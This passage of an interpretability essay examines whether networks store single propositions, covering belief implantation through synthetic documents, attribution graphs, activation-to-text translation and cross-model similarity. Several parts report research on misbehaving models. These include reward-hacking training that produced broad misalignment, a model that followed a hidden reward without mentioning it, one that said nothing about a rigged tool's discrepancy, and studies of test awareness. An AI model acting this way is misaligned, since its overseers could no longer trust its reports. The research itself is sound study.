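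The effects of document training usually appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly one to five million tokens. Models trained on varied documents did about as well on direct questions as models trained on the same number of paraphrases, but better on questions about the new fact's implications. Models trained only on English documents also gave the new answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, whereas a ROME edit about "cheese" may not affect answers about "fromage".

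Slocum and colleagues also found that a rank-one change to each weight matrix they trained was enough to implant a fact firmly, though this took ten passes through the documents instead of one. So the change needed to add a belief can be simple even when it affects many parts of a network.

### Side effects of implanted beliefs

Document training also has unwanted effects. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on documents saying that the ALS drug Relyvrio had excellent trial results. The model then sometimes brought up the drug when someone asked about a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in ordinary web pages or starting each document with a special marker made these mentions less frequent, but they were still somewhat more common than in the original model.

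Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found a broader effect when they trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, each on documents about a different false fact. They then asked the models whether various things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite" and the Ondari River. The average probability that the models gave to an invented thing being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. It rose only from 0.002 to 0.063 for famous fictional things such as Hogwarts, and hardly changed for real things.

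None of this follows from the implanted facts, but the model may reasonably have learned it from thousands of documents that treat made-up claims and names as genuine. It would then have learned both the facts and a greater readiness to accept unfamiliar names. A test of side effects cannot easily separate the two, because both come from the same documents.

Sutradhar and Roger also found signs that the new beliefs were partly separate. They put false statements in the prompt, translated the model's middle-layer activations into words, and counted how many of the ten most likely words at each point meant "false", "wrong" or something similar. The average count was 0.534 for the original model. Training a model on one false fact lowered it to 0.006 for that fact, but only to 0.324 for the false facts that other models had learned.

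### What a successful edit shows about separate storage

A clean edit changes the weights in a way that alters one answer but none of the other tested answers. This is evidence that a network can gain or lose one fact separately from others, at least for the facts the tests cover. It does not show where the fact was stored before the edit, and the old record may remain.

The old record can also keep having effects. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained models on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as acceptable. The models then spoke of it favourably. But when further training taught them to reward hack, they still became misaligned in many other ways, as models do if they associate reward hacking with bad behaviour. The paper concludes that training on synthetic documents adds new associations predictably, but that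 existing ones are hard to replace this way.

An edit may also change a model's answer without changing the proposition behind it. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) reports that models tend to give the edited answer even when the edit or the question contains the word "not". For example, an edit meant to teach a model that someone's native language is not French can make it answer "French". Such an edit strengthens a link between a name and a word, and anyone testing the model without negated questions would count that link as a new belief.

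*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that checking whether an implanted belief took hold is as hard as checking any other belief of a model. In both cases, the model may be playing a role or may answer differently in another context. For example, the model that Slocum and colleagues trained on the inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

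Another experiment by Sutradhar and Roger shows even more clearly that a model can use a fact widely and defend it without storing it in its weights. They trained a model on documents about roughly a thousand false facts and some true ones, each document preceded by a tag stating the fact it assumed. They then put new false facts in the tag. When asked about consequences or estimates, the model reasoned from most kinds of new fact nearly as often as a model trained on documents about that fact. In 47% of conversations, it also kept to the new fact after two challenges, compared with less than 1% for the original model, though models trained on the fact itself did so more often. The new facts reached the model only through the prompt and were never stored in its weights.

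## Which stored fact a model uses on a given occasion

Editing experiments change what a model stores, but they do not show whether the model used a particular stored fact to give a particular answer. The same question arises about which of Clouseau's two beliefs made him suspect the butler. One way to study this is to ask a language model a question that takes two facts to answer. If the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it may have combined the fact that Dallas is in Texas with the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences and used neither fact.

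Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the two-step route with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". The prompt doesn't name the singer, Stevie Wonder, so a model that takes two steps must first identify him internally. The researchers found strong evidence of this route for some kinds of question, but on average the evidence was much clearer for the first step than for the second.

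### How an attribution graph works

A year later, Anthropic published a method for tracing the steps behind an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, call the result an attribution graph and build it as follows:

1. They train a second network to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are very numerous, but only a few are active at once, and many respond to a recognisable concept such as Texas. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, has 30 million features.
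2. They run the model on one prompt and put the features in place of the MLPs. They hold the attention patterns and some scaling factors at their values from that run, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations.
3. The substitute now gives exactly the original output on this prompt, and they calculate how much each active feature contributes directly to each later one.
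4. They drop the features and connections that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the items in the graph and loses about 20% of the behaviour it explained. They then group similar features by hand.

The contribution of a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target on this prompt. The contributions to each feature add up to its total input, much as the shares of the train belief and the hotel belief added up to an output in the two-weight memory, except that the contributions in a graph come from active features rather than stored beliefs.

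A graph describes only one prompt because the attention patterns and corrections change with the prompt, and the connection strengths depend on the attention patterns. The features also come from a network trained to imitate one model, so a graph for another model needs new features. Ameisen and colleagues tried to interpret the connections between features that hold for every prompt, which would be closer to lasting storage. Interference between features often made these connections harder to understand than the graphs, though they helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

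### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a graph for the Dallas prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In simplified form, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital. The Texas and capital-naming features together activate features that favour the answer "Austin".

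The graph describes a substitute network, so the researchers tested it by changing activations in the original model. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital. The model then gave the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that were not capitals.

They also inhibited the Texas features during the Dallas prompt and activated California features taken from a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than inhibition alone, which does more than remove features because it pushes them to a negative multiple of their usual activation. To answer "Sacramento", the model had to use the stored fact that Sacramento is the capital of California, which the Dallas question does not call for. The US state represented in the intermediate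 step therefore determined which stored fact the model used next.

Neither of the two facts in the original answer has its own feature. The fact that Dallas is in Texas appears only as a connection from Dallas features to Texas features, and nothing marks the relation as location. Some features are more specific than "Texas", such as one that responds to law and government in the state, but it still represents a topic, not a claim about Texas.

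Most features stand for concepts, as one would expect from how the second network is trained. Training rewards it for reproducing the model's activations on many texts with few active features. A feature for Texas is useful for nearly every text about the state, but a feature for the proposition that Austin is its capital would be useful far less often.

The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can show that information about Dallas reached the end of the prompt, but not why the model moved it there. Researchers also cannot interpret the corrections, which stand for whatever the features missed. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successes.

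### When an answer has several sources

Besides the route through Texas, the Dallas graph has direct connections from Dallas features to Austin features. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. When the model named Michael Jordan's sport, for example, one route to "basketball" started from features for Jordan, and another started from the word "sport" and made sports in general more likely answers.

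Swapping Texas for California shows that the route through the state can outweigh the shortcut, but not how much the shortcut normally contributes to "Austin", because the experimenters choose how strongly to activate the new features. Some swaps needed stronger activation than others, especially when the replacement was not a US state.

Another experiment by Lindsey and colleagues resembles the case of Alice's two reasons for going to her office. It used a model trained on documents about the supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes, and the model had also been trained directly to act on it. When asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". It may have used what it had stored about reward models, or it may simply have learned a habit of mentioning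 chocolate whenever food came up.

According to the graph, both contributed, but the habit contributed more. Yet when Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features for reward-model biases, the answer changed to "vegetables". Checking only whether the answer changes would therefore identify the weaker source as a cause without showing that it was weaker. The size of each contribution is a better guide here, although the inhibition was again stronger than removing the features.

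Later studies of other models also suggest that answers depend on several parts of the network. *ADAG* (2026) describes groups of features automatically instead of by hand, and applies this method to a version of the Dallas question in Llama 3.1 8B. Intervening on a group labelled "capital city first token" made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4% probability. Intervening on a group labelled "Dallas Texas" still left "Austin" as the most likely answer, at 52.7%, with "Oklahoma" at 22.1% and "Atlanta" at 11.8%. Either other groups also carried information about the state, or the intervention removed only part of that information.

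In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what activates individual neurons and what each one adds to the output. They found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, and that making it get the fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. But these neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them.

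One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both when the model recalls the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it recalls the author of the fourth Gospel. The two facts share a neuron, but they need not be active together. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This makes separately active beliefs more plausible here than in Network A, where every proposition uses every hidden unit. But because the neuron adds the same name in both cases, one has to look at the rest of the network to tell which fact the model is using.

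### Reading single words from activations

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is a simpler way to look for intermediate steps. It uses many texts to estimate how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model later produces. For a single activation, it gives a ranked list of words.

*MicroLens* (2026) used it on the Dallas prompt in Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model. At the word "Dallas", "Texas" was among the top five words from layer 6, long before it could have outranked "Dallas". At the end of the prompt, "Texas" appeared at layer 23 and "Austin" at layer 26. Replacing Texas with California at the word "Dallas" made this model answer "Sacramento" too, but the same swap at another point made it name a state and stop. An intermediate result can therefore be present at a place where changing it does not produce the corresponding final answer.

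The J-lens averages over many positions in its sample texts, some of which give very noisy estimates. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, made a version that groups similar activations, calculates a separate estimate for each group and largely discards the groups that give poor results. This version recovers intermediate steps more reliably. Still, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, cautions that the lens's space of words only approximates what the model represents.

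A list of words still identifies only concepts, not how they are related. "Dallas" and "Texas" could both appear on the list after the model had read that Dallas is not in Texas.

### Finding which concepts belong together

Suppose a prompt states that Greg is a nurse and Laura is a physicist. A researcher who finds all four concepts in the activations still does not know who has which job. The model must somehow bind "Greg" to "nurse", because the same four concepts would fit equally well if the jobs were swapped.

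In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025) decoded such bindings. They trained simple classifiers to detect names, countries, occupations and foods in a model's activations. They then found a set of directions along which bound words have similar activations and unbound words do not. Combining the classifiers with these directions gives statements such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse).

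The researchers trained the probes on short texts built from templates, but the probes also worked when the texts were rewritten as stories or translated into Spanish. The probes' accuracy was close to that of the model's own answers to questions about the people in the text. This is a clear advance on probes for single concepts, since the output can be true or false.

The method works only in a small, closed world, where the researchers decide in advance which kinds of statement are possible and supply the relation between a name and an attribute. If the probe finds an occupation bound to a name, the output is that the person has that occupation. The method would need something more to distinguish a nurse from someone who wants to be one or used to be one. The probes can detect that a model has represented a statement about Greg from the prompt, but they do not search the weights for what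 the model learned in training.

The probes also gave correct statements in some cases where the model answered wrongly, for example because of a malicious instruction in the prompt or a gender stereotype about jobs. A model can therefore represent a proposition without acting on it, so finding Clouseau's belief about the train active while he thinks about the butler would not show that he used it.

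### Translating activations into sentences

The newest methods aim to describe an activation in ordinary language, without a fixed list of words or relations. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two networks together. One turns an activation $h$ into a text, and the other tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Training reduces the average error

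$$\lVert h - R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

where $V$ is the first network and $R$ is the second. They score the result on a scale where 0 means doing no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect recovery. Their networks reached 0.6 to 0.8.

A text can allow good recovery without being true, because the two networks could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the texts, shuffling their points and translating them into French. Recovery got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the texts' ordinary meaning.

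But the texts contain many false statements. For instance, when the model was given a passage about Korean historical records, one translation mentioned a particular chronicle that was not in the passage. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Deleting a true statement usually harmed recovery more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any individual statement was true.

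Both networks start as copies of the model under study, although the second keeps only the model's earlier layers, so they probably store many of the same facts. If an activation represented only Dallas, the first network could add "Texas" from its own stored facts, and the second could still recover the activation well. "Texas" in the translation would then be no evidence that the original model had represented Texas.

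A stronger check is to edit the translation and see whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turn the original and edited texts back into activations and add the difference to the model's own activation. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit". Replacing rabbits with mice in the translation changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

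They also asked the model for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the translations increased odd answers more than a random change to the activations did. This is better evidence that the translation captured something like a proposition, because neither "reward" nor "penalty" names a number and the effect depended on how the model interpreted the formula.

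In another case, researchers rigged a calculating tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The translations suggested that the model had worked out the sum before calling the tool, and an attribution graph confirmed that this earlier result influenced the answer more than the tool's output did. If the tool had returned 491, the answer alone would not have shown which source the model relied on, but the same kind of graph could still have compared their influence.

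Some beliefs are harder to check because there is no independent record of them. To find out whether translations can reveal that a model believes it is being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied how realistic the tests looked. As expected, testing came up less often in the translations when the tests were more realistic. But the translations also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests, so the translations may have reflected the topic of the conversation rather than a belief that the model was being tested.

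In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Anthropic's interpretability team says it has moved away from trying to understand networks completely, which has proved difficult, towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Translation into text is proving easier, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

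### Identifying an active fact without its storage

Much of this work does not require knowing where the weights store facts. In the Dallas case, researchers did not need to know which weights store the city's location to find that the model had arrived at Texas and that this affected its answer. Causal tracing could not have separated Texas from everything else the model had computed about Dallas.

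The approach works best for a fact that produces an intermediate result. "Dallas is in Texas" produces "Texas", which an experimenter can replace before the model continues. There is no such step to replace with "Austin is the capital of Texas", because it leads directly to the answer. To tell whether the model used that fact or a looser association between Texas and Austin, the experimenter has to examine how the model gets from Texas to Austin, or ask it other questions that depend on the same connection. Both methods shift the inquiry from the activations back to the weights.

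If Clouseau were a language model, researchers could therefore look for signs of the train and the hotel in his activations, estimate how much each belief contributed to his conclusion, and replace one while holding the other fixed. This would give a good answer if the two beliefs produced distinct intermediate results. If both led directly to "the butler is lying" through the same features, the activations might not be enough to show how much each contributed.

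## Whether different networks encode the same content alike

A systematic mapping from propositions to network states has to work on networks other than those used to find it, but most of the experiments on language models examined one model at a time. Comparing networks can show what carries over. The easiest thing to compare is the geometry of concepts, meaning which items a network represents as similar and which as different. Networks might also share a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. Ramsey and colleagues asked about the storage of one particular proposition, which is more specific than either.

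### Comparing networks by distances

Networks with different numbers of hidden units can't be compared unit by unit. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, compared distances instead, a method they developed further in a 2000 article. They gave two networks the same inputs and recorded the hidden activations that each input produced. Within each network, they measured the distance between every pair of activation patterns, and then they correlated the two lists of distances:

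$$r = \operatorname{corr}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,\ \lVert y_i - y_j\rVert\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the patterns that input $i$ produces in the two networks. Rotating, shifting or rescaling all the patterns in one network leaves $r$ unchanged.

In a small example, two networks with two hidden units each produce these activations:

| Input | First network | Second network |
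|---|---|---|
| Dogs have fur | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Cats have fur | (1, 0) | (1.2, 1.6) |
| Fish have eggs | (1.63, 1.9) | (−1.09, 4.88) |

In the first network, the patterns for dogs and cats are 1 apart, those for cats and fish are 2 apart, and those for dogs and fish are 2.5 apart. In the second network the distances are 2, 4 and 5, each double its counterpart, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. Yet no unit in one network responds like a unit in the other. For example, the first unit of the second network goes up for cats and down for fish, which neither unit of the first network does.

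The two networks have the same geometry but can still differ in whether they store "Fish have eggs", because that also depends on the output unit. Suppose a positive output means "true". If the first network's output unit adds 1 to the first activation, its outputs are 1, 2 and 2.63, so it classifies all three propositions as true. If the second network's output unit subtracts the second activation from 3, its outputs are 3, 1.4 and −1.88, so it classifies "Fish have eggs" as false.

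Laakso and Cottrell trained their networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They coded the samples in four ways. Three codes used readings of how much light a sample reflected at different wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as activity spread over several units. The fourth used only the sample's number in a list that happened to be sorted by colour. For each code, they trained five networks, each with three hidden units, from different random starts. In a second experiment, they varied the number of hidden units.

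| Networks compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same input code, different random starts | above 0.87 |
| Different codes for the light readings | above 0.8 |
| Same code, 3 to 10 hidden units | 0.93 on average |
| Light readings and list numbers, second experiment | about 0.3 |

In the second experiment, distances between hidden patterns correlated at only 0.23 with distances between the input light readings, so the networks had not simply copied their inputs. Laakso and Cottrell attribute the low figure in the last row to shorter training, but it still shows that networks can learn the same five categories while arranging the samples quite differently.

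Some of the agreement also follows from the task. A network with at least four hidden units could put all the reds at one point, all the yellows at another and so on, with every pair of points equally far apart. Any two networks that did this would have a correlation of 1 just because they had learned the same labels. Agreement on how the reds differ from one another would be stronger evidence of a shared geometry.

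*Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) introduced a similar method, which neuroscientists use to relate brain recordings to computer models. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues later argued that the method had led researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms. The toy networks show how this can happen, since the correlation between hidden patterns, even when perfect, doesn't measure what the output weights do with them.

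### Churchland against Fodor and Lepore

The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept's meaning depends on its position in a network's activation space, with similar concepts lying close together. Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected that positions are comparable only within a single space. Two people's brains have different neurons and connections, they argued, so nothing determines whether a position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Laakso and Cottrell designed their method as a reply. If meaning depends on how points lie relative to one another, the two spaces need not have matching dimensions, or even the same number of them.

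In 1998 Churchland adopted a method for matching brain states across different numbers of neurons as a "decisive answer". Fodor and Lepore replied in *All at Sea in Semantic Space* (1999) that the method answered a different question. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties such as hardness or weight, so matching brain states does not necessarily match their meanings.

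They illustrate the difficulty with the concept of a rock. One person places rocks on three dimensions, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. Another person gives rocks the same positions but adds a dimension for how alive something is, and thinks rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but it is doubtful that the two people have similar concepts of a rock.

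Fodor and Lepore are right that matching distances between activation patterns do not guarantee matching meanings. In the colour experiments, the researchers supplied the meanings by labelling each pattern with the sample that produced it and by training every network on the same five categories.

Their doubts about similarity matter even more for propositions, because very similar propositions can differ in truth. For example, someone in a coma on their deathbed is in a state similar to death but is not dead. Distances can at best measure how similar two contents are.

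Calvo Garzón (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, raises another problem for Churchland. Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different histories could share concepts when, for instance, one knows how far Nebraska is from Guadalajara and another has never heard of Guadalajara. Calvo Garzón argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't help Churchland answer this, because the networks all learned about the same colour samples. Laakso and Cottrell varied the input codes, the number of hidden units and the starting weights, but not what else the networks knew, which Ramsey and colleagues thought would change how a proposition is stored.

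### Clusters as bearers of content

Shea (2007), in *Content and its vehicles in connectionist systems*, argues that clusters of activation patterns carry a network's content, rather than individual units. Patterns that lie close together in one layer have similar effects on the next layer, whatever the weights are. A network that has to give many different inputs the same output can therefore make progress by moving their hidden patterns closer together.

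On this view, a cluster represents a property that its inputs share, that inputs in other clusters lack, and that matters for the task. The standard example is NETtalk, a network that learned to convert written letters into speech sounds. Its hidden patterns formed separate clusters for vowels and consonants, although its training specified only individual sounds. If a new input falls into an existing cluster, the network treats it like the other inputs in that cluster, which helps explain how the network can generalise. A network can also misrepresent an input by putting it in the wrong cluster.

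Clusters may support a projectible predicate. For example, "has a cluster for vowels" can apply to networks with different weights and different numbers of units, and it helps predict how they will treat new words. Shea's account is also less demanding than the distance test, because two networks may both have a cluster for vowels even if they place it differently relative to their other clusters, which would lower the correlation of distances.

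Clusters explain generalisation because each covers many inputs. If "Dogs have fur" and "Cats have fur" fell into one cluster in Network A, that cluster would not distinguish them. Giving every proposition its own cluster would avoid this, but clusters would then no longer explain how the network handles new propositions. A cluster's content is also about the current input, roughly "this is a vowel", so it could be an active belief but not a standing one.

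### Whether larger models converge

Much recent work on comparing networks responds to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the hypothesis that as models grow and improve, their representations converge towards one that reflects the statistical structure of the world. This is supposed to happen even between a model trained on images and one trained on text.

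One common test compares nearest neighbours. For each item, such as a photograph and its caption, the researcher lists the $k$ items that each model represents as most similar to it and counts how many appear on both lists. Other tests compare the whole pattern of similarities, much as Laakso and Cottrell did.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) found two reasons why larger models can seem more alike than they are. First, many similarity scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and the excess grows with the number of dimensions relative to the number of items. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report only the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so the deeper pair has more chances to score high by luck.

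To correct for both problems, they shuffled which item in one model was paired with which item in the other, recalculated the best match many times, and counted only similarity above what shuffling typically produced. The trend towards convergence then largely disappeared from the measures of overall similarity. The models still agreed on which items were neighbours, though the distances to those neighbours did not converge. Neither problem should affect the colour networks much, since they had one hidden layer of at most ten units and 627 samples.

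Measures of overall similarity differ from neighbour counts in scale, and also in using numerical similarities rather than just which items are related. You, Jang and colleagues (2026) separated these two differences in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* They joined all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest total link length, then counted the links that two models' trees share. This measure covers the whole set of items but ignores exact distances. By this measure, vision-language models still converged after the correction.

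They then gave each shared link a weight that falls as the models disagree about its length:

$$w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_X(i,j) - \log D_Y(i,j)|}{\tau}\right)$$

$D_X$ and $D_Y$ are the distances in the two models after rescaling, and a smaller $\tau$ requires closer agreement. As they reduced $\tau$, the trend towards convergence weakened. But the test is strict. At $\tau = 0.01$, which they call moderate, a mismatch of 1% reduces a link's weight to about 0.37, and a mismatch of 10% reduces it to less than 0.0001. The distances in the two models may therefore still agree roughly, which would be enough for a rough mapping.

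Researchers have not settled how far convergence extends. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove a trend in overall similarity, so the correction does not rule out wider convergence.

Even if two networks converged completely, that wouldn't settle what their states represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that similarity measures based on statistical association can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to foxes and to some reddish dogs, it might represent foxes and be mistaken about the dogs, or it might represent anything that is a fox or a reddish dog and not be mistaken at all. Two networks could share this state, and the association still wouldn't show which of these it represents.

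Models with similar representations can also use them differently. According to *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), hard problems spread a model's attention more thinly, which makes the representations of different models more alike even when the models reason differently. The shared representations contained task-relevant information that the models did not use.

### Translating between networks

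If two networks have a similar geometry, it should be possible to translate activations from one into the other. Model stitching tests this by connecting the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, usually with a simple translation fitted between them. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) calls it a rigorous test of interchangeability. If the combined network works well, the later layers can use what the early layers produced, which is stronger evidence of similar encoding than a high similarity score.

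Most such translations require paired data, which show which activation in one model corresponds to which in the other. In 2025 Jha and colleagues showed that a translation between embedding spaces can be learned without any pairs. The three-item example suggests why this is possible. Only one point in the first network is 1 away from one neighbour and 2.5 away from the other. Only one point in the second network has distances in the same proportion, 2 and 5, so the two can be matched without labels, and both are "Dogs have fur". This would not work if the three points were equally far apart. The result also weakens the objection that the labels supply the whole correspondence, because part of it can be recovered from the distances between points.

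Fitting a translation for each pair of networks can count as a systematic mapping. Each translation applies to only one pair, but the procedure that produces it can apply to networks nobody has examined yet, just as the rule for adding "Fish have eggs" to Network A gives different values in different networks. The procedure has to produce translations that work on items left out of the fitting. The translations should also be simple, because a large translating network could learn the answers itself, and its success would then reveal little about the two models.

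But this would be a mapping between representations of propositions, not between beliefs. In the toy example, a perfect translation doubles and rotates the first network's patterns to give those of the second, including the pattern for "Fish have eggs". The second network still outputs "false" for that proposition. If we also translated the first network's output weights, they would give "true", but that would be the first network's output in the second network's coordinates. To find out what the second network stores, we have to examine its own weights.

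### Sparse autoencoders and their stability

Another way to compare networks would be to list the concepts that each one represents. Many researchers have hoped to obtain such lists from sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of parts. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation $x$ into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, uses this list to approximate the original activation:

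$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$, $f_i$ is the strength of that feature in this activation, and $b$ is a constant. Many of these features resemble those in attribution graphs. For example, one responds to percentage signs and another to words for how often something happens.

If the model itself used these features, a second autoencoder trained on it should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the features of each pair as closely as possible and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7 with those of its match.

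Two autoencoders for one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, shared 42% of their roughly 33,000 features. Two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 features, shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine autoencoders for the small model, about 35% of the features in each still had no match in any of the others. Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

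Longer training increased the overlap, and an older type of autoencoder was more stable. The overlap is smaller between larger autoencoders, and *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) reports the same pattern using another matching method. Autoencoders with 512 features matched on 91.8% of them, while those with 32,768 matched on 54.5%.

These random starts are those of the autoencoders, not the language models, so the results show that the same model can yield different lists of features, not that two models represent concepts differently. A mapping that referred to "feature 12,314" could fail after someone retrained the autoencoder, even if the language model had not changed.

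The differences between the lists may be less serious than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, but together they reflect structure that does recur. Two autoencoders may describe the same plane using different pairs of directions. A mapping could then refer to the plane instead of either autoencoder's directions.

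### A direction for truth

A list of concepts does not show whether a model accepts or rejects a proposition, but a truth direction might. Slocum and colleagues trained probes on a model's activations to find such a direction. A probe trained on some facts also worked on others, so the direction it found was not tied to a single proposition.

The direction cannot be copied directly to another model, because the two models' units do not correspond. Researchers can instead repeat the procedure of collecting true and false statements and fitting a new probe, as Slocum and colleagues did separately for two models of different sizes. A translation between models might also carry a direction across. *Convergence Without Understanding* cites 2025 work by Huang and colleagues on bridging representations between language models to transfer behaviour, which is different from transferring a test for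 truth.

Network A has a truth direction by design because its output unit draws a boundary between "true" and "false", and every network with the same kind of output unit has one too. This direction can be used to tell how a network classifies "Fish have eggs", but it does not show which of the network's other weights put the proposition on the "true" side.

### One proposition in several networks

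The best evidence for transfer concerns the geometry of concepts, at least in which items are neighbours. For truth directions, Slocum and colleagues provide evidence that a procedure works in more than one model. No published study appears to have shown that networks trained from different random starts store a single proposition in corresponding ways.

The closest result is about entities such as people and places. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026, *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*) searched seven language models for neurons that respond consistently to one entity across many prompts. In every model, these neurons were mostly in the early layers, although the design does not require this. The same neurons responded when a prompt named the entity by an acronym, with a misspelling or in another language, and still did so after further training taught the model to follow instructions.

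This regularity across models could guide a search in a new one. But finding a neuron for an entity does not locate a fact about it. The effect of these neurons on the models' answers also varied between model families.

Even a single network may encode the same fact in more than one way. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) found that different parameters support the same fact when a model uses it for different tasks. A mapping would then have to specify both the proposition and the task, or be based on something the encodings share.

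*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small language models trained in the same way from different random starting points. Their large-scale organisation was very similar, including how they grouped kinds of text pattern, but some details differed for reasons the researchers did not investigate. The way a network encodes a single proposition could easily be one of those details.

The models for a direct test already exist. The Pythia family includes nine versions of each of four small language models, trained from different random starts, and *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) uses them to study attention heads that attend to the previous word. A researcher could choose a fact that all nine versions of one model have learned, use eight of them to develop a rule for finding the weights that store it, and apply the rule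 to the ninth. The rule would have to predict which change to the weights removes the fact and which other answers that change affects. The same test on copies of Network A would be small enough to check at every step.
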